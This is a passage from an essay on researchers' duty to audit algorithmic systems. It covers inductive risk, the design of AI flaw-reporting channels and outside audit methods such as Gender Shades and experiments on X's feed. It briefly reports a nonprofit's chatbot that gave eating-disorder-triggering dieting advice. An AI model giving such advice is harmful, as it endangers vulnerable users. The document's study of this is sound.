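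The excuse is weaker for monitoring than for many other joint projects, such as holding up a collapsing bridge, because one person can test one system and the result is useful whatever the others do. People may still use it, though. It is easy to say you are ready to help and hard for anyone else to check, so in practice a shared duty probably needs organisations that can assign the work and reward it.

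### What universities, funders and journals would owe

Clean results do little for a career at present, so a university that accepted a share of the duty would have to count them in promotion decisions and create some posts with this work in the job description. Journals would have to publish clean results and repeat tests, including tests of systems that have changed since the last audit. Funders would have to pay for all this over many years, because a three-year grant may end just as the operator rewrites its software. Researchers would also need legal protection. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in January on a standard promise from HackerOne, a company that manages the reporting of security flaws, under which firms agree not to sue over good-faith AI research, though only for systems they own or control.

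The National Academies' *Fostering Responsible Computing Research* (2022), which an expert committee wrote for the US National Science Foundation, supports some of these proposals. It recommends that tenure committees value scholarship on the ethical and social effects of computing. The expert committee points out that tenure committees adapted before, when computer scientists began to publish mainly at conferences. It also wants research sponsors to support techniques for auditing systems, large shared computing and data resources, and partnerships that give academics access to industry data, with safeguards against ending funding or restricting publication without adequate cause. Its advice for journals and conferences has less bearing on monitoring, though a footnote on reproducibility mentions that they could publish interesting negative results. The committee admits that there is "little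 if any empirical data" on whether its recommendations would work.

Assigning the duty to institutions only partly solves the problem of shared responsibility. Universities, like computer scientists, have no common procedure for making decisions, and each can wait for the others to act. A large public funder, by contrast, can announce a programme on its own authority, divide the systems among teams so that they don't overlap, and pay teams the same whether or not they find problems. The collective duty therefore seems most definite for large funders, less definite for any one university, and least definite for the database researcher, whose main obligation is to support such a programme and take a turn in it if one exists.

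### What the professional bodies ask

In June 2018 the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, adopted a new code of ethics addressed to instructors and students as well as practitioners (ACM, 2018). Under the code, computing professionals have an obligation "to report any signs of system risks that might result in harm", and they may need to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. "Any signs" is a low threshold, but ACM also warns that "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful" and tells professionals to assess the situation carefully first. They also have a special responsibility to give objective and credible evaluations to the public as well as to employers and clients.

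The code gives much less guidance on examining systems. It calls for continual monitoring of how society uses systems that have become part of its infrastructure, but makes this the responsibility of the organisations that develop them. Outsiders have only a general responsibility to foster public understanding of computing and encouragement to do volunteer work for the public good. The code therefore never requires the database researcher to test anybody's hiring software.

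Enforcement is light in any case. Don Gotterbarn, who chaired the group that wrote the code, said in Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) that the association had disciplined or expelled some members under the previous code, from 1992, but "it didn't happen a lot". He said the aim now was to talk with people and companies and help them remedy any harm.

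The National Academies committee argues that computing researchers have obligations even when other people build the products from their work, chiefly to state clearly what their methods can't do and where people should not use them. It also thinks researchers should warn the public and governments about possible harms. Such advice, it suggests, might have helped government agencies that adopted face recognition or parole software and discovered serious bias only after deployment.

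Researchers can give that advice only if somebody has examined the software. Yet none of the committee's eight main recommendations makes researchers responsible for testing systems that other organisations have put into use. The proposed funding for audit techniques comes closest. Both documents clearly support a duty to report and a duty to take care over one's own work. They also lend some support to a duty to look, but neither endorses one.

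### How sure to be before reporting

Suppose the statistician has checked with a dozen other applicants, and the pattern mostly holds. It could be age discrimination or a coincidence. He has to decide how much evidence is enough, and he can't settle that from the evidence alone.

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that every scientist faces this decision. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough. How strong it must be "will depend on how serious a mistake would be". We need to be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

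Rudner wrote about the final verdict, but Heather Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that the same problem arises well before it. Her example is research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats dosed with dioxin. Pathologists re-examined the slides of the female rats' livers in 1980 and 1990, and each evaluation gave different numbers of tumours. A contractor had assembled the seven experts of 1990 at the paper industry's request. They could not agree and resorted to majority votes. Their findings led Maine to relax its regulation of dioxins.

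An auditor deciding which advertisements count as harmful to teenagers has to classify borderline cases, much as a pathologist does with borderline slides. Calling them all harmless will miss some harmful advertisements, while calling them all harmful will raise false alarms. The auditor has already made that choice by the time a regulator sees the totals. Concealing which account received each advertisement from the people who label them prevents some bias, but they still have to decide what to do with borderline cases.

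Douglas does not let values replace evidence. Concern for older applicants can be a reason to act on weaker evidence of age discrimination, but it doesn't make the discrimination more likely to be real.

A short calculation makes the trade-off explicit. Let p be the probability that the system does the harm, F the cost of a false alarm, and M the cost of a missed harm. If the statistician reports, he risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. If he stays silent, he risks missing a real harm, with an expected cost of p × M. Reporting is the better choice when

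(1 − p) × F < p × M.

Adding p × F to both sides gives F < p × (F + M), so he should report when

**p > F / (F + M).**

If a missed harm is nine times as bad as a false alarm, then F = 1 and M = 9, and the threshold is 1/10. The researcher should report any harm that is more than 10% likely, even though most reports just above that line will be wrong. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a missed harm, then F = 9 and M = 1, and the threshold rises to 90%. That might be the case if an alarm would make hospitals switch off a useful diagnostic tool when the suspected fault is only a slight delay for some patients.

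The probability in this rule is easy to get wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 hiring systems do serious harm, and a test flags 90% of the harmful systems and 10% of the harmless ones. It flags 45 harmful systems and 95 harmless ones, so a flagged system has about a 32% chance (45 in 140) of being harmful. A researcher who took the test's 10% error rate to mean that a flagged system was 90% likely to be harmful would greatly overestimate the probability. At 32%, he should still report under the first set of costs but not under the reversed costs.

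Now let another team repeat the test on the 140 flagged systems, with errors unrelated to the first team's. On average it flags 40.5 of the 45 harmful systems and 9.5 of the 95 harmless ones, which raises the chance of harm to 81%. One repeat does a great deal here, which is a practical reason for journals and promotion committees to reward replication. (If both teams use the same faulty method, of course, the second result adds much less.)

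The rule leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- **Further testing.** The researcher can often wait and gather more evidence. This makes sense if the result could change the decision, and if the delay does little harm.
- **Reports that fail.** The formula assumes that a report ends the harm. If only half of reports do, each one prevents an average of 4.5 units of harm instead of 9, and the threshold in the first example rises from 10% to 18%.
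- **Who pays.** A false alarm mainly hurts the company and its staff, while a missed harm hurts applicants. Putting both on one scale assumes that a gain to one group can make up for a loss to another.
- **Reputation.** Each false alarm makes the next warning less believable, so F grows for someone who reports often.

No formula supplies F and M either. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that formal methods and general rules can't resolve such trade-offs, and that researchers should acknowledge the values involved. The calculation is useful mainly for working out what someone who stays silent must believe. A researcher who thinks harm is 30% likely and says nothing is treating a false alarm as more than three-sevenths as bad as the harm, and should be willing to defend that judgment.

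Some defenders of the value-free ideal say that a scientist's job is only to state how probable a hypothesis is, and that others can decide what to do. Rudner replied that stating a probability already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Douglas adds that decision-makers never see the choices behind the number, as with the liver slides.

This argument continues, but monitoring doesn't have to wait for the outcome. Telling a regulator that a system is probably harmful is an action with consequences, so even somebody who wants values kept out of scientific conclusions can agree that they belong in a decision to raise an alarm. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* takes a related position, conceding that critics were right about Rudner's original argument but repairing it for scientists who advise policymakers.

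### Whom to tell, and when

The damage a false alarm does depends heavily on who hears it. A mistaken private email wastes an hour of an engineer's time, but a mistaken newspaper story can ruin a small company. Keep M at 9 and suppose, for illustration, that the damage is 0.1 if only the operator hears the false alarm, 1 if it goes to a regulator in confidence, and 6 if it goes to the public. The thresholds are then about 1%, 10% and 40%. A researcher who puts the probability of harm at 32% after one test should tell the operator and the regulator but not yet the newspapers. Once the second test raises her estimate to 81%, she may go public.

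These figures assume that the harm is still going on at each step. If the operator fixes the fault promptly, there is less to gain from publicity, but if the operator ignores the message, the case for going further is as strong as before.

In computer security, researchers who discover a hole in a program usually tell the vendor first and publish later, because only the vendor can close the hole and early publication would help attackers. This reasoning applies less well to unfair hiring software. News that a ranking disfavours older people doesn't help anyone break into a system, and older applicants continue to be rejected while the fault is kept secret. The operator may also benefit from the fault, or quietly change the system before anyone else can confirm the fault. An observer who tells the operator first should therefore keep dated evidence and give the operator a date on which she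 will go to the regulator.

Even when reporting to the operator first is right, the operator may have no way to receive the report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no reporting channel at 36% of them, and only 18% addressed AI risks explicitly. Policies most often covered conventional security problems. Model extraction, in which outsiders copy a model, was in scope in 90% of cases, but harmful output in only 45% and hallucination, where a model makes things up, in 17%. Yet most of the public incidents they compared with these policies concerned content, which is much closer to what independent observers worry about. Someone who reports a social harm through a channel for security bugs may be told that it is out of scope.

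In 2025 Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed changes to this system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. According to the Knight Institute at Columbia University, the paper calls on AI developers to adopt a new standard for protecting outside researchers, handling their reports and coordinating the response. Its most ambitious idea, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, is a Disclosure Coordination Center, a public clearinghouse for known flaws and what developers are doing about them. Such a center would help because flaws are often "transferable". A trick that makes one company's chatbot give dangerous advice may well work on chatbots that other companies trained on similar data, and those companies need to know too.

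Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, followed this up by studying 12 existing reporting systems and consulting 49 experts. They define a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow a system to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or undesirable effects, whether or not harm has happened or was intended. They found that many AI researchers didn't know where to send reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. The lack of anonymity must discourage junior researchers who may one day want a job at the company concerned.

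Longpre and colleagues built a form with six required fields that can produce one report for many recipients. Their July 2026 announcement, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), estimates that notifying a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. The tool is still a demonstration, and only a few organisations receive reports through it.

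These proposals would make the duty to report easier to fulfil, and so make neglecting it harder to excuse. They don't help anyone decide what to look for, and they cover only some systems and some recipients. Longpre and colleagues designed their tool for general-purpose AI, such as chatbots, and for sending reports to developers, security coordinators and incident databases. A researcher with evidence against a specialised hiring product would still have to find the right employment regulator herself and work out how to reach the applicants.

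Applicants still have a claim to know about a fault in the software after it is fixed. The repair helps future applicants over fifty, but those already rejected may want to apply again or seek compensation. If neither the operator nor the regulator tells them, the researcher still has a reason to publish.

Under Kevin Elliott's "ethics of expertise", scientists should give information in a way that helps the public and its representatives make their own decisions. Elliott, a philosopher who has written about disputes over low doses of toxic chemicals, borrows from informed consent in medicine, where a doctor explains the options and the patient chooses. A report on hiring software that followed this model would give the size of the effect, the likelihood that it arose by chance, the standard of fairness the researcher used and what another standard would have shown. Readers who weigh false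 alarms and missed harms differently could then apply their own threshold.

The comparison with medicine has limits. A patient who doesn't like the risks can refuse the operation, but an applicant usually can't refuse the software and still be considered for the job. A clear explanation is of little use to her unless an employer or a regulator acts on it. That is a reason for researchers to write for employers and regulators as well, and to tell them plainly what action the evidence would justify.

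## What outside audits have been able to show

A duty to look for harm requires some way of finding it, so the second premise in the case for monitoring is that academic researchers can detect the harm algorithmic systems do. Most of them have to try from outside. Their several methods suit different questions, and a method that works well on one system may be useless on another.

### Matched inputs

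In an older kind of discrimination study, researchers send employers pairs of applications that differ only in, say, the applicant's name. The same idea works for software:

1. Choose one feature to test, such as age.
2. Prepare pairs of inputs that are identical apart from that feature.
3. Submit both and record what comes back.
4. Repeat with many different pairs, so that one odd result doesn't decide the matter.

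If the outputs consistently differ, the feature must be the reason, because nothing else changed. The database researcher could take several hundred résumés, alter only the dates, and see whether the versions that suggest an older applicant rank lower. That would be strong evidence that the software penalises age. It wouldn't show how many real applicants had lost out, because her résumés may not resemble theirs. With a chatbot, she would also have to submit each version many times, since the same question can produce different answers.

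*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Systems* (2021), a survey of the field, describes a test of five commercial image-tagging services. Researchers placed images of people on backgrounds that carry gender stereotypes and submitted them to each service. Adding a background made three of the services worse at recognising gender.

The design requires a system that outsiders can query. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, a study of campaigns against harmful systems, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) point out that outsiders cannot query software an organisation runs internally, such as a tool that helps social workers assess child welfare cases. Hiring software is often run internally too, so the database researcher might have to find a cooperative employer before she could test anything.

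### Gender Shades

Some features are hard to vary on their own. Changing the skin colour in a photograph, for example, may also change the lighting and contrast. Researchers can instead compare how well a system does on different groups of real people, if each group is large enough.

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, did this for software that classifies a face as male or female. One existing set of test faces contained only 4.4% darker-skinned women, so a system could fail most of them and still score well. The two researchers built a new set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled the skin types. In April and May 2017 they ran the photographs through services sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. These are the error rates that *Gender Shades* reports:

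| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft** | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| **Face++** | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| **IBM** | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

A customer who saw only the last column would have had no reason to suspect a problem with any particular group. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors.

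The European parliaments' pictures tended to be sharper, which might have explained the disparity, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa's parliament. Its pictures were all of comparable quality, and its members had the widest range of skin types. Within that group, Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, reports that later tests of other companies' image software found similar disparities.

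### How sure an auditor can be of a gap

A gap between two groups may be partly luck, because a different set of faces would have given slightly different error rates. Take Microsoft's figures for darker-skinned women (20.8%) and darker-skinned men (6.0%). Their shares of the 1,270 faces come to about 271 women and 318 men. The gap is 14.8 percentage points, and its standard error, which measures how much it would typically vary from one set of faces to another, is

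√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

= √[(0.208 × 0.792)/271 + (0.060 × 0.940)/318] ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 points.

The 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, is 14.8 ± 5.5, or roughly 9 to 20 points. Zero is far outside it, so chance is a very poor explanation for the result.

Smaller gaps are much harder to find. Suppose the true error rates were 3% and 1%, and an auditor wanted an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of faces needed in each group is about

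(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.0291 + 0.0099) / 0.0004 ≈ 765.

If the error rates were 2% and 1%, an auditor would need about 2,300 faces in each group to detect the difference reliably. The parliamentary set has 271 darker-skinned women, so an audit that easily exposed a 15-point gap would probably miss a one-point gap. A one-point gap still means 10,000 extra errors per million people, and a widely used service can easily process a million.

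The interval also accounts only for chance in which faces were chosen, not for the possibility that formal portraits of politicians differ from the pictures the software is used on. Buolamwini and Gebru expected error rates to be higher on less carefully taken photographs.

### Whether naming the companies helped

The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and made them public in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first study had not named, Amazon and Kairos. All three original companies had released new versions by then, IBM after 66 days and the others after about six months. The table shows the difference in error rate between each company's best and worst groups.

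| | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft** | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| **Face++** | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| **IBM** | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| **Kairos** | not tested | 22.5 points |
| **Amazon** | not tested | 31.4 points |

This suggests that public naming works, but the comparison is flawed. Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so nobody knows how much they had improved since then. Kairos, at least, also knew about the first study, because its head had responded to it publicly.

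*Saving Face* (2020) provides some of the missing evidence. On a different set of faces, the gap was only 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon, which by then had also been publicly audited and had released an update. For Clarifai, which had no such history, it was 19.1 points. Because the faces were new, it is also less likely that the companies had merely tuned their software to the old test. But Microsoft and Amazon had narrowed the gap only on the task the auditors measured, and still had large gaps on other tasks.

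None of these audits tested the most dangerous use of such software, which is matching a face to an identity. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms that do this. It found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

Measurement choices can also change a result considerably. IBM ran its own version of the *Gender Shades* test on its new software and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97% for the same software. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%, so the 16.97% figure is more relevant to a customer who acts on every answer.

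In June 2020, during the American protests over racial justice, IBM left the facial recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until there was a federal law. Johnson and colleagues report that many organisations cited the *Gender Shades* audit when they adopted such moratoriums, though it had been public for more than two years before the protests.

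### Sock puppets, scraping and donated records

A face classifier gives the same result for a photograph no matter who submits it, but what a social media feed shows depends on the user's history. To audit a feed, a researcher therefore has to make up a history or use a real user's.

A *sock-puppet audit*, the usual kind for social media, uses artificial accounts with invented profiles. To test whether a video service treats teenagers differently, a researcher might open twenty accounts that give their age as 15 and twenty that give it as 30, have all forty watch the same videos for the same length of time, and record what the service recommends next. She should also compare accounts within each group, because even identical accounts rarely get identical feeds. A difference between the age groups matters only if it is larger than the differences between identical accounts.

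The method lets the researcher control everything the account does, so she can isolate the effect of age. The audit shows how the service would treat a user who watches videos the way she programmed the account to, but it doesn't show whether any real teenager does.

*Scraping* means using a program to copy web pages in bulk. It can show what people posted or whom they follow, but not who saw a post. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) used scraping, with consent, to collect the names of the accounts that 2,387 participants followed.

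*Data donation* uses real people's histories. In the same study, some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in their feeds to a file, which they sent to the researchers. This is better evidence of what people see than any invented account, but it depends on volunteers. Only 599 of the 4,965 people who finished the study (12%) ran the extension at the end, and they may have differed from the rest.

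Outsiders can also use donated data to study systems they can't query. Johnson and colleagues describe a coalition of legal aid groups and researchers in Missouri that worked with home-care nurses to fill in assessments for 1,200 patients and estimate the effects of a proposed formula for allocating care. The coalition found that the formula would severely cut care for a large group. In Spain, the government refused an outside audit of software that rates the danger to victims of domestic violence, so a non-profit organisation held telephone interviews with women who had been assessed.

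| Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Matched inputs** | Whether one feature changes the output | How many real people this affects |
| **Sock puppets** | What a service shows an account with a given history | Whether real users have such histories |
| **Scraping** | What people post and whom they follow | Who saw it |
| **Data donation** | What the donors saw | What everyone else saw |
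| **Reordering a live feed** | How a change in ranking affects people | What the operator's own ranking does to them |

### Skewed advertisements and a health score

Advertisers tell a platform whom they want to reach, and the platform then decides which of those people see the advertisement. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) studied this second step on Facebook. It found that delivery could skew towards particular groups even when the advertiser targeted very inclusively, and that the advertisement's budget and content each contributed to the skew.

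An advertiser's budget can affect who sees a job advertisement. Suppose it costs two cents to show the advertisement to a woman and one cent to show it to a man, because more advertisers are competing for women. A platform that tries to get as many views as possible for a small budget will show it mostly to men. Fewer women will hear about the job, even though the advertiser asked to reach everyone and nobody intended to exclude women. The advertisement's content can also affect who sees it, because the platform predicts which users will find it relevant, and those predictions can follow stereotypes.

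Individual users cannot notice this harm by omission, but the study shows that outsiders can detect it, at least where they can place advertisements themselves and compare who receives them. That doesn't mean they can tell how much of the skew in other companies' job advertisements comes from the same causes.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help. Scores of this type affected millions of people. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, so the score did not measure need equally well for both groups.

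The score used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a measure of illness. But black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them at the same level of sickness. Correcting the disparity would have raised the percentage of black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Testing with matched inputs could not have found this fault, which was in the choice of target. Two invented patients with identical records apart from race might well have received identical scores. The researchers needed to compare scores with real people's health, and Johnson and colleagues credit a "rich dataset" that gave insight into a system in live use. The study is good evidence that academics can detect serious hidden harm, but weaker evidence that they can do so with only black-box access.

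According to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*, the researchers found that changing what the score predicted reduced the bias by 84%. The remedy was fairly simple, but that figure doesn't show how many hospitals adopted it.

### Experiments on a live feed

The designs described so far measure what a system does. Much of the worry about social media concerns its effects on people, and researchers need an experiment to measure those. Two teams have run such experiments on X without the platform's help, which until recently seemed necessary because only the platform could change the feed.

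Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, a preprint of work that *Science* published in 2025, wrote a browser extension that reorders the feed before the user sees it. It works as follows:

1. The user opens the "For You" timeline, and the extension intercepts the posts and sends them to the researchers' server.
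2. A language model picks out the political posts and scores each from 0 to 8, one point for each of eight attitudes it expresses, such as support for political violence or hostility to the other party.
3. The server counts posts that score 4 or more as hostile and moves them down the feed or adds extra ones, depending on the user's group.
4. The user sees the reordered feed after a delay of about three seconds. Control groups have the same delay but an unchanged feed.

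The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with the first three as a baseline, and 1,256 people completed it. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare changes of this size to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. Anger and sadness also changed in the expected directions while people were reading, but the researchers found no lasting change in emotions.

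Both intervals come close to zero, so the effect could be very small. The two effects are about equal, even though the first group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its controls and the second only 23% more. That may just reflect how imprecise the estimates are. The finding is more credible because the two experiments agree, and because 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

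The participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X on a desktop computer and already saw some political posts, and the final survey came one day after the experiment ended. More importantly, the researchers tested their own ranking, so they showed that a feed with more hostile posts makes people colder towards political opponents, but not that X's algorithm has that effect compared with no algorithm.

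Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own ranking. In 2023 X let users choose between the algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which contained only posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The researchers recruited users through the polling company YouGov, assigned each at random to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The 4,965 who finished were divided between two experiments, depending on which feed they had used before.

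Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved people's opinions to the right. About 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, against 20% of those who didn't. Those who switched were also more likely to have a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky (41% against 33%). Among people who had been using the algorithm, switching it off had no detectable effect on these opinions.

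The donated feeds suggest why. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed about 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal ones, 27% more from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who switched to it were more likely to start following conservative activists. People keep following the same accounts after they leave the algorithm, so turning it off doesn't undo its effect. This could explain why an earlier study with Meta that only switched algorithms off found no effect on political attitudes.

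Another possible explanation is that the people who had chosen the chronological feed, who were older and better educated than the rest, react differently. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could measure and got similar results, but they acknowledge that unmeasured traits may matter.

The study that switched users between two feeds found no effect on hostility between the parties. This is consistent with the effect Piccardi and colleagues found, because they removed nearly all the hostile posts from a feed, while both feeds in the other study contained plenty.

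Because Gauthier and colleagues worked independently of X, they had to take most participants' word that they had stayed on the assigned feed, and the sample was too small to compare subgroups reliably. The work costs less than one might expect. Piccardi and colleagues paid each participant $20 for finishing, about $25,000 in total, though that leaves out recruitment, software and several researchers' time.

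The experiment also came before X's code update of 2025, so it cannot tell us what the present feed does to anyone's opinions.

### Why studies of YouTube disagree

Researchers have long disputed whether YouTube's recommendations lead viewers towards extreme political videos. They disagree partly because different study designs can give different answers, even when each study is done correctly.

Suppose one in every twenty videos YouTube recommends is slightly more extreme than the one the viewer has just watched. One researcher runs a sock puppet that always clicks on the most extreme recommendation. It reaches very extreme material within a few steps, and the researcher reports a path to radicalisation. Another recruits 1,000 real viewers and records what they watch. Nearly all ignore the more extreme recommendations, and the few who watch extreme videos mostly reach them through links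 from other websites, so she reports that recommendations play little part. A third scrapes years of public comments and finds people who moved from mild channels to extreme ones, but cannot tell why they moved.

Sock puppet audits show where YouTube's recommendations can lead, while panel data show where people usually go. Anyone asking whether YouTube radicalises people needs to say which of these they mean and what they are comparing the recommendations with, since viewers might find the same videos through search if there were no recommendations.

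Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier studies of YouTube and Google Search that found little evidence of *filter bubbles*, in which an algorithm surrounds people with content they already agree with. This is somewhat reassuring, but the finding concerns how narrow people's information is, not how extreme it becomes. A rare harm can also go unnoticed in an average. Suppose recommendations doubled the share of viewers who adopt violent views, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. By the formula used for face classifiers, an experiment would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this, far more than either team had on X. On a service with a hundred million viewers, the same effect would mean 100,000 more people with violent views.

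A null result from an outside audit often means only that the harm isn't both large and common. This limitation matters for the first premise of the case for monitoring, which concerns serious harm, because some of the worst harms are probably rare.

### Systems that learn from their users

Matias and Wright (2022) argue in *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* that nobody can test an adaptive algorithm for bias, because it reflects people's behavior rather than judging impartially. They use "bias" to mean a fault in something that is supposed to judge people independently, such as a court's risk score. Reddit's ranking was instead designed to reflect what was popular, and in 2014 it spread stolen intimate photographs of the actor Jennifer Lawrence because users kept clicking on them. Matias and Wright add that society would be no better off if Reddit had spread stolen photographs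 of famous men equally.

The other main example is a list that the Chicago police used to decide whom to watch, which gave priority to people who had more contact with the police. Officers might stop one man four times a year on his street and stop another, equally law-abiding man only once. If an auditor submitted two records with four stops each, the software would give both the same score, whatever the men's race, and pass the test. But the police would then use the list to send more officers to the first man's street, where they might stop him six times the next year, raising his score again. The harm comes from this cycle, which a test of the software alone doesn't cover.

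This is a good argument against relying on matched inputs and against treating any single test as proof of fairness. It doesn't show that outsiders can't detect harm in adaptive systems. Facebook's advertising system also adjusts to its users, and researchers still measured who received the advertisements. Matias and Wright themselves list a known pattern in which advertising markets sometimes learn to show fewer job opportunities to women and people of colour, which someone had to establish by comparing groups. The experiment on X's feed needed no standard for an unbiased feed, because it compared people who had used the algorithm with people who hadn't.

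Outside audits are more convincing about remedies. In 2012, after advocacy groups complained, Instagram restricted searches for content that promoted self-harm and eating disorders. The people who promoted this content adapted and gained popularity. An auditor who correctly detects such a harm may still recommend a remedy that makes it worse, so it would be sensible to measure again after the operator has acted.

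### How often detection leads to withdrawal

Johnson and colleagues studied 40 algorithmic systems that critics had said should be abandoned, including chatbots, facial recognition, and software that allocates welfare benefits. Operators had abandoned 24 of them, and the other 16 were still in use.

The study's 60% success rate can't be generalized to all campaigns. The researchers picked cases to cover many fields and needed enough public documents to reconstruct what had happened, which excluded campaigns that nobody reported on. If audits had exposed harm in 400 systems and only these 40 had attracted much attention, the same 24 withdrawals would be 6% of the total. The study also counted a system as abandoned if a single customer had dropped it.

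Johnson and colleagues call large audits highly effective at prompting withdrawals of algorithmic systems, although a sample like theirs would tend to miss audits that everyone ignored. Publicity also mattered a great deal. Oregon's human services department decided to stop using a child welfare tool two weeks after an Associated Press story about similar software, four years into the project.

Products that people use directly were withdrawn faster than systems that organisations apply to them. In 2023 an activist posted screenshots of a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, which had given her the sort of dieting advice that can trigger an eating disorder. An executive at first accused her of lying, but two days after the problem was announced the association said it would shut the chatbot down, without any need for an academic audit. In Arkansas, it took three years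 and a court ruling to get rid of an algorithm that had cut disabled people's home care. In a similar case in Idaho, the lawyers spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time. The systems that people can neither avoid nor inspect therefore seem to be the slowest to be withdrawn, and they are also the ones that researchers should study first under the argument from dependence.

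Many operators repair a system and keep it. Several hundred hospitals used a model from Epic, an American medical-records software company, to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Outside investigations from 2021 onwards found that it was less accurate than reported and raised many false alarms. Epic rebuilt it with different inputs and a different target, and recommended that each hospital train the model on its own data. This is probably better than withdrawing a tool that could save lives if it worked. Repair does less for people who object to a system's purpose, such as surveillance, because making the system more accurate doesn't change that purpose.

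A system that one city drops may also stay in use elsewhere. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol, software that predicts where crimes will happen, but the company that made it still had contracts with dozens of other cities. The company changed its name to Geolitica, and another police technology firm later bought its intellectual property and kept versions of the software in use.

In most cases the operator left past decisions as they were. Employers did not review the résumés their software had rejected. Exceptions include the British exam boards, which replaced every grade an algorithm had assigned in 2020, and the Dutch government, which paid €30,000 to each family that an algorithm had falsely accused of benefits fraud.

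## What companies can see that outside researchers cannot

Obermeyer and colleagues could show that a health score underestimated black patients' needs because they had records from a system in use. Most outside researchers lack such records. The operator of an algorithmic system usually has *privileged data access*, meaning that it alone holds the logs, the experiments, the model's internals and the records of what each user saw. An outsider may therefore detect a harm but be unable to tell how many people it affects, what causes it, or whether the company already knows about it.

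### What an operator holds

| Record | A question it would help to answer |
|---|---|
| **What each user saw, and when** | How many 15-year-olds saw advertisements for diet pills last month? |
| **Internal experiments** | Do people become more hostile because of the ranking, or would they have done so anyway? |
| **Ranking signals and their weights** | Does an angry reaction lift a post further than a like does? |
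| **Moderation records** | Does the company act on complaints in Hindi as often as on complaints in English? |
| **Earlier versions** | Did last year's update cause the fault, and did the repair remove it? |
| **Model internals** | Does a chatbot work out a user's politics and adjust its answers to suit? |

Around 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's news feed weighted reactions such as the angry-face emoji five times as heavily as likes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) recounts that the company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Outside researchers could have noticed that angry posts did well, but they could not have seen that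 the formula's weighting was part of the reason.

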